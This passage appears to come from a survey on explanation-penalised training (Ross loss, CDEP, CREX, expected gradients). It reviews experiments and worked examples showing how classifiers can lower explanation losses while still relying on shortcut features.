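Murdoch and colleagues examined the phrase "used to be my favorite" in a review from a restaurant site. The phrase is negative as a whole, but contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Four other explanation methods gave "favorite" neutral or negative scores because their score for a word included the influence of the surrounding words.

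Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to other architectures. They gave each type of layer a rule for passing on the two parts:

- A linear or convolutional layer multiplies $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by its weights separately. It divides its bias, a constant that it adds to the result, in proportion to the sizes of the two products.
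- A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns $\beta$ into $\text{ReLU}(\beta)$ and $\gamma$ into $\text{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta)$.
- A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, finds the largest sum $\beta + \gamma$ and keeps both parts from that position.

After every layer, the two parts still add up to the network's true activation, but the rules determine how it is divided between them. Suppose a ReLU receives −1 from the chosen group and 3 from the rest. Its output is 2, and the rule assigns 0 to the group and 2 to the rest. Without the group, the output would have been 3. The group's score is zero even though the group changed the output, so a loss with a target of zero would not penalize this effect.

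*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) says that contextual decomposition only approximates a word's effect on the predicted label. It was still a good explainer by the standards of its time. Murdoch and colleagues compared its word scores on short film reviews with the coefficients of a logistic regression and found a correlation of 0.76. The next best explainer reached 0.72, and the others at most 0.51. On longer reviews from a restaurant site, contextual decomposition was no better than the best alternative. All these tests used networks trained without any penalty on the scores.

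### What CDEP penalises

For each training input $x_i$, the user of CDEP lists one or more groups $S$ and a target score for each. The loss adds up the distances between scores and targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - \text{expl}_{x_{i,S}} \big\rVert_1$$

Here $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is the group's contribution, which Rieger and colleagues first convert to the scale of probabilities, and $\text{expl}_{x_{i,S}}$ is the target. For a patch in a skin photograph, the group is all the patch's pixels and the target is zero. Heo and colleagues point out that the explainer takes the mask as an input. It therefore gives one score for the whole patch, whereas the Ross loss sums a separate penalty for each pixel.

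Training with the Ross loss requires second derivatives, because its explanation is already a derivative and gradient descent must calculate how that derivative changes with each weight. Contextual decomposition calculates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ during the forward pass, along with the prediction. Gradient descent can therefore treat $\beta$ as another output of the network and needs only first derivatives. Developers can also freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and train only the last few, without calculating gradients for the frozen layers.

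Rieger and colleagues claim that CDEP needs only a small, constant amount of memory beyond ordinary training, while gradient methods more than double the memory needed. Their measurements on a small digit network don't show this advantage. CDEP used about 50% more memory than the Ross loss, and one pass over the data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the Ross loss and 4.7 without a penalty. They report that CDEP quickly becomes the more efficient method when the early layers are frozen.

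Because CDEP scores groups of features, it can also penalise interactions. A group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores, and Singh and colleagues use such differences to measure interactions. In their example "not very good", "very good" is strongly positive, but adding "not" makes the phrase negative. A user can set a target for "not very good" without setting one for each word. In an image, a user can set a target of zero for each individual pixel without constraining larger groups.

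### Coloured digits and gray squares

Rieger and colleagues used that last option on ColorMNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour. The colours are inverted in the test images, so a network that relies on colour will misclassify them. Because a single pixel carries colour but no shape, they penalised the scores of randomly sampled single pixels to make the network use groups of pixels instead. They compared CDEP with the Ross loss and with expected gradients, which averages gradients between an input and other examples, and repeated the experiment thirty times.

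| Test accuracy (%) | No penalty | Ross loss | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 31.0 |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on ColorMNIST. Expected gradients reached that level only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image. CDEP did better than chance, and its accuracy rose with the strength of the penalty. Since colour was misleading in every test image, this is good evidence that the network had begun to use shape. But its accuracy was still only 31%, so Rieger and colleagues overstate the result when they call CDEP the only method that "captures and removes color bias". Elsewhere they say that it only partially shifted the network's focus. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) repeats the result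 under the more cautious heading "Towards reality check".

Rieger and colleagues add that anyone could solve the task by converting the images to a single colour channel. They chose the task because they could use it to measure how much the network depended on colour.

On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is a gray square in a corner, all three penalties worked about equally well. The square does not overlap with the digit, so a mask can separate them, whereas the ColorMNIST shortcut is in the same pixels as the digit. The difference between the two experiments suggests that the choice of explainer matters more when the shortcut and the proper evidence overlap.

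### Skin photographs

The most realistic test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), of which 2,282 showed cancer. To find the coloured patches, Rieger and colleagues divided each photograph into segments and selected those whose average colour differed strongly from what they call a typical Caucasian skin tone. This rule saved them from marking thousands of images by hand, but it could mark healthy skin as a patch if the patient had darker skin.

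They started from VGG16, a large convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained only its final, fully connected layers. They report AUC and the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers the network finds with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct. They calculated both scores on the whole test set and on the test images without patches.

| Training | F1, no patches | F1, all images | AUC, no patches | AUC, all images |
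|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, without the patched training images | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Ross loss | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP had the best scores, but on images without patches its F1 was only 0.02 higher than the F1 from leaving the patched images out of training. That lead is larger than the spread between runs (standard deviations were below 0.012), but each score is an average of only three runs. Leaving out the patched images discards about half of the benign photographs and requires the same rule for finding patches as CDEP.

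The poor result for the Ross loss is hard to interpret. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features. But they had to use batches of 16 images because of memory limits, and a learning rate above $10^{-5}$ made the loss numerically invalid. They acknowledge that these limits prevented a wider search for good settings. They could not test expected gradients on these photographs because the method needed too much time and memory.

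The scores also don't show whether the CDEP network still reacts to patches. On images without patches, a higher score indicates that the network recognises lesions better, which can have several causes. A more direct test would be to add a patch to a photograph of a cancer and check whether the prediction changes, but Rieger and colleagues do not report one.

They inspected both networks with a different explainer, Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from a convolutional layer's activations and the output's gradients with respect to those activations. After CDEP training, the heatmaps gave less importance to the patches. Grad-CAM is an independent explainer here, but they compared the heatmaps by eye, on example images, and did not measure how often the heatmaps improved or by how much.

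The same heatmaps revealed a second shortcut. Doctors often place a ruler next to a lesion they think is cancerous. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found some kind of measure in 13% of the cancer images and 5% of the benign ones. Both the ordinary network and the CDEP network had learned to use this shortcut. No mask marked the rulers, so the penalty did not apply to them.

### Planted words and a penalty that raises reliance

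Rieger and colleagues also planted shortcuts in a collection of short film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and trained an LSTM on three versions of it:

- In the first version they inserted the word "text" into every positive review and "video" into every negative one. On test reviews without this pattern, the ordinary network had 56.6% accuracy and the CDEP network 75.4%.
- In the second they exchanged "a" and "the" so that each appeared in only one class, which affected 27% of the reviews. Accuracy was 57.8% with ordinary training and 68.2% with CDEP.
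- In the third they did the same with "he" and "she", which affected about 2%. On the test reviews that contained these pronouns, accuracy was 64.2% with ordinary training and 78.0% with CDEP.

As with Decoy MNIST, the planted pattern no longer holds in the test data, so these gains are evidence that the model relied less on the planted words. The recovery was probably incomplete, because Murdoch and colleagues reached 87.2% with an LSTM on the original version of this dataset, although their network and training differed. Rieger and colleagues did not try the other penalties on these reviews.

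In another experiment, Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to make a network give more importance to a feature. They used the COMPAS dataset, which records whether defendants reoffended within two years, and measured how often a network recommended incarceration for defendants who did not reoffend. With ordinary training, this rate was 47% for black defendants and 22% for white ones. Hiding race from the network only changed the rates to 44% and 23%, because race is correlated with other features such as age.

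They then used CDEP to raise the importance of race and its interactions, so that the network could learn how the other features differ between the two groups. The rates fell to 39% and 20%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 68%. These figures are averages of five runs, and the rate for black defendants had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The result indicates that an importance target above zero can be useful, but they did not directly test how much predictions depended on race, for example by changing the race in a defendant's record.

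### Comparing the three losses

The Ross loss uses annotations that mark irrelevant features, while CREX uses annotations that mark the words a prediction should be based on. CDEP accepts a target score for any group of features. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares six methods of correcting models through feedback on their explanations, and recommends combining feedback on what the right explanation is with feedback on what it is not. CREX partly does this, because it uses the rationale both to lower the scores of unmarked words and to require the prediction to depend on the marked ones.

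In the table, the Ross loss and CDEP times are for one pass over the data on the same digit task. The CREX times are for a full training run on film reviews, so only the increase over ordinary training is comparable.

| | Ross loss (2017) | CREX (2019) | CDEP (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to the input | Change in the output after deleting a phrase or sentence | Contextual decomposition |
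| Form of rationale | Mask of irrelevant features | Words that justify the label | Groups of features, each with a target score |
| What the loss penalises | Squared gradients of masked features | Scores outside the rationale; high confidence without the rationale; uneven scores for the remaining words | Distance between a group's contribution and its target |
| Source of the extra cost | Second derivatives | Another run of the network for each deletion | Two sets of activations in the forward pass |
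| Training time, compared with no penalty | 11.2 against 4.7 seconds | 18.1 against 2.5 minutes | 17.1 against 4.7 seconds |

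## How the loss can fall while the model relies on the same features

The Ross loss, CREX and CDEP each add a penalty to a classification loss that the model can still lower by using the shortcut. Training may therefore change the weights in a way that only lowers the explainer's scores, if this gives a lower total loss than giving up the shortcut.

A classifier with two features is enough to put numbers on this. The signal $s$ is the evidence that people want the model to use, and $c$ is the shortcut. Each is either +1 or −1. The logit is

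$$z = s + 2c$$

and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the probability of the positive class. Suppose that in the training data $c$ always matches the label, while $s$ matches it in 80% of examples. The average classification loss is then 0.10. A classifier that uses only $s$ can do no better than to give its answer a probability of 80% every time, and its average loss is 0.50. Giving up the shortcut therefore costs 0.40 per example. If another change removes the penalty for less than that, the total loss is lower.

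### When the shortcut is worth keeping

Giving up the shortcut $c$ raises the classification loss less when the signal $s$ predicts the label better. If $s$ matched the label in 99% of examples, the best classifier without the shortcut would have a loss of only 0.056, so keeping $c$ could reduce it only slightly. This may be one reason the Ross loss worked so well on digits with gray squares, where the digits alone were enough for 96% accuracy.

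The drop in accuracy seems to be larger on skin photographs. When Heo and colleagues trained a network on them with the Ross loss, accuracy on benign images without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Only benign images have patches, so the absence of a patch had been a clue to cancer. The penalty may also have weakened the network's use of the lesion itself, which would lower accuracy on cancers too.

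A model may not learn to rely on the intended features even when they predict the label well. In Heo and colleagues' task with half-image decoys, the digits were enough to classify almost every image, but training with the Ross loss alone recovered only part of that accuracy. The decoy was much simpler than the shape of a digit, and networks tend to learn simple patterns first.

A model has many easy ways to lower the loss while relying on the same features if the explainer uses a single layer, or only the slope at one point, but few if the explainer accounts for the whole network and for large changes to the input. Even when there are many, gradient descent moves in small steps from its starting point and may never reach the lowest-loss solution, so we can't infer from the incentive alone how often trained networks end up lowering the loss this way.

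The problem also affects penalties that use no human rationales. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes training that makes attribution maps follow geometric transformations of an image, but points out that a model may achieve this consistency in its explanations and still be sensitive to the transformations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that researchers have manipulated attribution maps on purpose, but an explanation loss can have a similar result without anyone intending it.

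### Confident predictions flatten the probability

The simplest explainer for the two-feature classifier is the gradient of $p$ with respect to $c$, which equals $2p(1-p)$ because the weight on $c$ is 2. At $s = c = 1$, the logit is 3 and $p$ is 0.953, so the gradient is 0.090 and its square is about 0.0082.

Doubling both weights gives $z = 2s + 4c$. At the same point, the logit is now 6 and $p$ is 0.998. The squared gradient falls to about 0.0001, roughly 84 times smaller, although the weight on the shortcut is twice as large. Flipping $c$ to −1 still reverses the prediction, and $p$ drops to 0.12, compared with 0.27 before the doubling, so the classifier is more confident in its wrong answer.

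Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this problem saturation. Functions such as the sigmoid have flat regions where the gradient is close to zero even for an important feature. Larger weights here lower both the explanation loss and the classification loss.

The effect is weaker where the signal and the shortcut disagree. At $s = -1$ and $c = 1$, doubling the weights raises the squared gradient from 0.155 to 0.176, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.020.

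### What log probabilities change

The Ross loss uses the gradient of the summed log probabilities instead, which Ross and colleagues found worked best in practice. This gradient does not fade as confidence grows. For a classifier with $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the log probability of class $k$ is

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to a feature $x$ is

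$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}$$

The second part is the same for every class, so adding up the $K$ derivatives subtracts it $K$ times:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_k \log p_k = \sum_k (1 - K p_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

With two classes and a single logit $z$, this becomes $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of $z$. As $p$ approaches 1, the factor approaches −1, so the penalty approaches the squared slope of the logit. In the example, the doubling raises the Ross term for $c$ from about 3.3 to 15.8, so the penalty now rises with the weight on the shortcut, as its users would want.

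This penalty has a different weakness. At $p = 0.5$ the factor multiplying the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero however steep the slope is. Take a classifier with equal weights, $z = 2s + 2c$, and an example where $s$ is −1 and $c$ is 1. The logit and the penalty are both zero, but flipping $c$ lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.02. With more than two classes, the terms can also cancel at other probabilities. For example, if the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, a feature that raises the second logit exactly as fast as it lowers the third adds nothing to the penalty.

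Smaller weights bring every example closer to $p = 0.5$. If the original weights of the two-feature classifier shrink tenfold, the Ross term at $s = c = 1$ falls from 3.3 to 0.0009. The predicted class stays the same, and flipping $c$ still reverses it. But the classification loss on that example rises from 0.05 to 0.55, so shrinking the weights is a good way to lower the total loss only when the penalty is very heavy.

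Erion and colleagues ran into a related problem when they penalised differences between neighbouring pixels' scores. A network could make the penalty arbitrarily small, without changing its predictions, by scaling all the scores towards zero. To prevent this, they divided the scores by their standard deviation before calculating the penalty.

### Flat at every training example

A network can also satisfy the Ross loss at full confidence. Replace $c$ in the logit by

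$$g(c) = \text{relu}(2c+1) - \text{relu}(2c-1) - 1$$

This function, built from two ReLUs, is −1 when $c$ is below −0.5, is 1 when $c$ is above 0.5, and rises with slope 2 in between. It equals $c$ at the two values of $c$ that occur in the data, so $z = s + 2g(c)$ gives the same output as before on every training example.

The slope at $c = 1$ and $c = -1$ is now zero, so any penalty on gradients at the training examples is also zero, whether it uses probabilities, log probabilities or logits. But flipping $c$ when $s$ is 1 still moves the logit from 3 to −1.

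In the invented training data, this network has a classification loss of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the network that stops using the shortcut. The penalty is zero for both, so raising $\lambda$ doesn't change the comparison. Larger changes to the input do reveal the difference between the networks, as the table shows for $s = c = 1$.

| Measured for $c$ at $s = c = 1$ | $z = s + 2c$ | $z = 2s + 4c$ | $z = s + 2g(c)$ |
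|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient of $p$ | 0.0082 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Ross term | 3.3 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Fall in $p$ when $c$ is set to 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Fall in $p$ when $c$ is flipped to −1 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Average slope of $z$ from $c=-1$ to $c=1$, times the distance | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The last row works because the logit has to rise by 4 between the two values of $c$. If it is flat at both ends, it must be steeper in the middle, and an average over the whole path includes the steep part.

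Weight decay discourages this steep solution because it favours smooth functions. The smoothest way to climb from −1 to 3 is a straight line, which the Ross loss does penalise. Heo and colleagues showed this on a small two-dimensional problem in which the vertical coordinate was irrelevant. They trained a three-layer network with the Ross loss and no weight decay, and its decision boundary was almost vertical at every training point but curved between them. With strong weight decay, the boundary became straight.

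They also proved a version of this result for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models whose smoothness is easy to control. Even when the slope with respect to the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature can still change the output. The size of this change shrinks only if the whole family of functions is very smooth. The proof does not cover neural networks. Smoothing a model with weight decay also makes it harder to learn from the relevant features, because weight decay acts on all features.

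Heo and colleagues compared the gradients of two trained networks on the half-image decoys. The median size of the gradient over the decoy was 0.0023 for the network trained with the Ross loss and 6.7, almost 3,000 times larger, for a network trained to give the right answer over a range of decoy values. Yet the two had similar accuracy on images with misleading decoys, 72.5% and 68.1%. The decoy could therefore still mislead a network whose gradient over it was tiny at the training images. Heo and colleagues suggest that the Ross loss had smoothed the network so much that it also responded less to the digits.

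Ghitu and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how far the gradients of masked features can vary when those features change. On the original Decoy MNIST, the Ross loss lowered this bound from about 500 to 4.4. On photographs of healthy and infected leaves, where the shortcut is the background, the bound was about 4,000 with ordinary training and 4,500 with the Ross loss. Bounds of this kind are loose, so the true variation may be much smaller, but the results suggest that the success on Decoy MNIST can't be assumed to carry over to photographs.

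### Computation that the explainer does not read

The explanation loss can fall without changing the model's function if the explainer misses part of the network. Suppose the shortcut $c$ reaches the logit by two paths, $z = s + ac + bc$, and the explainer uses only the layer that contains $a$. Training can lower $a$ from 2 to 0 and raise $b$ from 0 to 2. The explainer's score for $c$ then drops to zero, but the output stays the same for every input, including inputs that never occur in the data.

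Unlike saturation or flat steps, routing a shortcut around the layer being explained does not show in the function that the network computes. Input gradients depend only on that function, so the rerouting does not affect them. Erion and colleagues call this property implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for all inputs must receive the same scores. An explainer built on the activations of one layer, such as Grad-CAM, lacks this property and can miss a shortcut carried by connections that skip the layer.

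At the extreme, an explainer's scores may not depend on the model's weights at all, so a loss based on them would give training no way to adjust the weights. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) cite a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues that found several such explainers. Input gradients passed the test. Shao and colleagues warn more generally that training may fail to converge if the explainer is unfaithful.

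### Unmarked features that carry the same information

The mask can also omit a feature that carries the same information as a marked one. Suppose the example has a third feature $d$ that always equals $c$ in the training data, and someone marks only $c$. The network can switch to $z = s + 2d$, which keeps its classification loss at 0.10 and reduces the penalty on $c$ to zero.

In this case the explainer is right that the network no longer uses $c$, so this is not training the explainer in the strict sense. Flipping $c$ alone would also reveal no problem. But the predictions still depend on the same misleading information, and they will fail in the same places as before if $c$ and $d$ have a common cause that is absent when people use the model. Improving the explainer can't help, because the problem is that the mask leaves out $d$. Detecting this requires either a test that changes both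 features or data from a source where neither predicts the label.

The rulers in the skin photographs were a similar unmarked shortcut, although they were not copies of the patches. Shao and colleagues describe another possible case, in which they trained a network to tell horses from dogs and penalised it for using the source tags printed on some photographs. After this training, the explainer highlighted the horse or its rider. They concede that the rider might also be a shortcut, so the network could mistake a dog with a rider for a horse, but they did not pursue the question.

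### Averaging gradients along a path

One response to these problems is to use a better explainer in the loss. Erion and colleagues argue that penalties on input gradients change the decision boundary locally but often don't change how the model makes decisions. They propose expected gradients, an extension of the integrated gradients method.

Integrated gradients compares an input with a reference input, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies the average by the difference in each feature. The choice of reference is awkward, because with a black image as the reference, black pixels always score zero. Expected gradients uses other training examples as references instead:

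$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $x'$ is a randomly chosen training example and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the position of a point on the line from $x'$ to $x$. The feature scores add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output, a property called completeness.

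If half of the training examples have $c = -1$, expected gradients gives $c$ a score of 2 in the example at $s = c = 1$ for both $s + 2c$ and $s + 2g(c)$, so using the flat step $g(c)$ no longer avoids the penalty.

Averaging over many points would make training slow. The inventors of integrated gradients recommended 20 to 300 gradient calculations for each explanation, and Erion and colleagues cite a study in which training with that method took up to 30 times as long as usual. Erion and colleagues found that a single random reference and a single point per training example are enough, because the errors average out over many steps. In the example with $g(c)$, one such sample gives 0 with probability 3/4 and 8 with probability 1/4, so the average is 2. This method adds one gradient calculation to each training step.

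In their comparison, Rieger and colleagues found that expected gradients was too slow and used too much memory for the skin photographs. Erion and colleagues attribute the performance differences reported there to errors in the reimplementation of their method, and say that expected gradients often trains faster than CDEP.

Their best evidence that the explainer matters comes from an experiment on leukaemia. They trained networks to predict how well a drug would work, based on patients' gene activity, with a penalty that encouraged similar scores for related genes. Predictions improved significantly over ten training runs when the explainer was expected gradients, but not when it was plain gradients with the same penalty. They also didn't improve when the team replaced the map of related genes with a random one, so the gain came from the biological knowledge rather than from regularisation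 in general. However, the penalty used no human rationales for individual inputs, and the experiment measured accuracy rather than reliance on a known shortcut.

In another experiment, a penalty that made neighbouring pixels' scores similar more than doubled accuracy on very noisy photographs but lowered it from 93% to 85% on clean ones. Erion and colleagues had allowed a drop of up to 10%. When they allowed a drop of only 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

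Completeness fixes the total of the scores, though, and not how they are divided among features. Consider the logit

$$z = 3s + h(c-s)$$

where $h(u)$ is zero for $u$ between −1 and 1, $4(u-1)$ above that range and $4(u+1)$ below it. For all four combinations of $s$ and $c$ this gives the same output as $s + 2c$. But on the line from $s = c = -1$ to $s = c = 1$, the difference $c - s$ is always zero, so the whole change in the logit counts towards $s$. With the invented training data, the score of $c$ at $s = c = 1$ falls from 2 to 0.4, while the score of $s$ rises from 1 to 2.6.

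Only references that differ from the input in $c$ alone are certain to expose the reliance, and real photographs almost never differ in just one feature. The function is contrived, and its existence doesn't imply that training would find it. Expected gradients rules out the flat step as a way to lower the score, but a low score still doesn't guarantee low reliance.

### Influence functions

Shao and colleagues changed the explainer in another way. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if someone altered one of its training examples. For a training example with input $x$ and classification loss $\ell$, its effect on the weights is

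$$H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell$$

The mixed derivative $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ describes how a small change to each input feature would alter the direction in which training moves the weights. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It is enormous for a large network, so Shao and colleagues replace its inverse with the identity matrix, which leaves it out. They then sum the mixed derivative over the weights and multiply the result, feature by feature, by the gradient that Ross and colleagues use. The penalty for each marked feature is the square of this product.

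Shao and colleagues report that this penalty corrects a network in fewer passes over the data than the Ross loss, with sharper explanations near the decision boundary, though training on Decoy MNIST took 9 minutes, compared with 7 for the Ross loss. But the penalty is a product, so it is zero wherever the Ross gradient is zero, and the network with $g(c)$ would satisfy it as easily as it satisfies the Ross loss.

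They tested reliance directly by scrambling parts of the photographs. In the horse and dog photographs, they scrambled either the area of the source tag or everything else. In the leaf photographs, they scrambled either the background or the leaf. A network that uses the right evidence should do well when only the irrelevant area is scrambled and badly when only the relevant area is scrambled.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Ross loss | Shao and colleagues |
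|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, tag area scrambled | 71 | 81 | 84 |
| Horses and dogs, only tag area intact | 74 | 65 | 76 |
| Leaves, background scrambled | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Leaves, only background intact | 70 | 54 | 51 |

On the leaves, the network trained with influence functions could no longer use the background to do much better than guessing, and it had learned something from the leaf. The result for horses and dogs is less clear. Shao and colleagues count it as a success because 84% is higher than 76%. But with only the tag area intact, their network did as well as the ordinary one, so it could apparently still use the tags when nothing else was available. The Ross loss reduced that ability more. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so small differences in the table may be noise.

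### Penalising gradients over a range

Ghitu and colleagues kept the input gradient but penalised it over a range of values. For each training example, their loss penalises the largest gradient with respect to the masked features as those features vary by up to a chosen amount $\epsilon$. In the example with $g(c)$, the step is flat from $c = 1$ down to 0.5, so the penalty is still zero if $\epsilon$ is below 0.5. If $\epsilon$ is above 0.5, the range includes the steep part, where the logit has a slope of 4.

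Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, a gradient-based search, or calculating an upper bound. Sampling and searching can miss the steepest point. The upper bound accounts for every point but usually overestimates the maximum.

Ghitu and colleagues also tried the Ross loss with a smoother explainer, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy on the worst group of images was 85% with either explainer. On the leaves, it was 65% with the plain gradient and 62% with the smoothed one. The upper bound raised it to 95% on the digits and 82% on the leaves. The leaf comparison is rough because results for both versions of the Ross loss varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs, though the bound's result varied by only about one point. They report no results with the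 bound for the two larger pretrained networks in their experiments, where they used sampling and searching instead.

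## What checks with other explainers and other rationales found

Researchers have used two main checks to find out how often real training lowers an explanation loss without changing what the network relies on. They examine trained networks with independent explainers, or they repeat the training with irrelevant or random rationales. If accuracy improves just as much with random rationales, the information in the human ones did not cause the improvement.

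Ferreira and colleagues made a detailed check with independent explainers. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a pretrained transformer that can read long texts, to classify 6,920 short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The rationales came from a rule applied to the dataset's existing ratings of individual phrases. Each of their main results averages 15 training runs with different random seeds.

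The researchers tested the classifiers on held-out SST reviews and on four other collections: Movies (long film reviews with human rationales), IMDB film reviews, Amazon film and television reviews, and Yelp business reviews. The Movies reviews averaged 786 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 25 for SST. To get rationales for a second out-of-domain set, they also annotated 50 short Yelp reviews, mostly by correcting a language model's drafts.

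### Local and global explainers

A transformer processes a text in layers. In each layer, the vector for a word takes in information from other words, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. A local explainer uses only one layer, while a global explainer covers all or most of the network. Ferreira and colleagues used one local explainer and four global ones:

- Top-layer attention, the local explainer, scores a word by the weight it gets in the last layer, when the network builds the vector that the classifier reads.
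- Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers.
- Input times gradient multiplies each word's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector.
- ALTI also follows attention through all layers, but takes into account the vectors that the weights multiply.
- DecompX splits every vector in the network into contributions from the input words and carries these contributions through all the layers, including the parts that have no attention weights. They ran it with and without the final classification layer.

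They used the first three as guided explainers, in separate training runs. ALTI and DecompX take too much time and memory to use during training, so they served only as independent explainers.

Attention rollout is a product of matrices. If $A^{(l)}$ holds the attention weights of layer $l$, with one row for each position in the text, then for a network of $L$ layers

$$R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I$$

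The identity matrix $I$ represents the connection that passes each word's vector to the next layer unchanged.

Suppose a two-layer network is given "Saw it Friday, great movie", and the classifier uses the vector at a start position. In the first layer, "movie" gives a weight of 0.8 to "Friday" and 0.2 to itself, while the start position attends only to itself. In the top layer, the start position gives all its weight to "movie". Top-layer attention therefore scores "movie" at 1 and "Friday" at 0, even though the vector for "movie" contains information from "Friday". Rollout gives 0.3 to "movie", 0.2 to "Friday" and 0.5 to the start position.

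A loss on top-layer attention can affect the lower layers only through the vectors they pass upwards, while a loss on rollout also acts directly on every layer's attention weights.

### Joint and constrained training

Joint training minimises the usual sum of the two losses. Ferreira and colleagues tried values of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 for $\lambda$ and chose the settings with the lowest classification loss on validation data.

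Constrained training sets a limit $b$ on the explanation loss:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

To choose the limit $b$, they first trained networks on the explanation loss alone, then set $b$ close to the lowest values these networks reached. The constrained network therefore had to match the rationales almost as well as networks trained only to match them.

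The table gives each explainer's agreement with the rationales on SST validation reviews. Agreement is measured by AUC, the chance, in per cent, that a word inside the rationale scores higher than a word outside it. The last two columns give F1, averaged over the two classes. Each row names the guided explainer.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1, SST test | F1, Movies |
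|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
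| Constrained, input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

### Joint training changed the top layer

Guiding top-layer attention raised its agreement with the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6, but agreement for DecompX barely changed, from 57.5 to 57.8. Ferreira and colleagues also calculated agreement separately for each layer and found a change only in the top layer. They then compared how each independent explainer ranked the words. The rankings for guided and ordinary networks were about as similar as those for two ordinary networks with different seeds.

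ALTI is the exception, with agreement rising from 59.0 to 64.5. This could reflect a small real change, but ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention weights, so agreement may have risen only because those weights changed. When a network was trained only to match its attention to the rationales, its agreement rose to 78.2 on ALTI but fell to 53.0 on DecompX, which supports the second reading.

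The most likely explanation is that the lower layers kept combining information from all the words, and the top layer then took that information from the rationale words' positions. So computation that the explainer does not measure can lower the loss in practice as well as in theory.

Joint training with the two global explainers had little effect even on the guided explainer. With rollout, agreement rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, and the explanation loss was 0.064, although 0.032 was achievable. Ferreira and colleagues then raised $\lambda$ to as much as 100. The explanation loss fell to its minimum, but the classification loss rose, more with rollout than with attention. A developer who chooses settings by classification loss will therefore tend to pick a network whose explanations largely fail to match the rationales.

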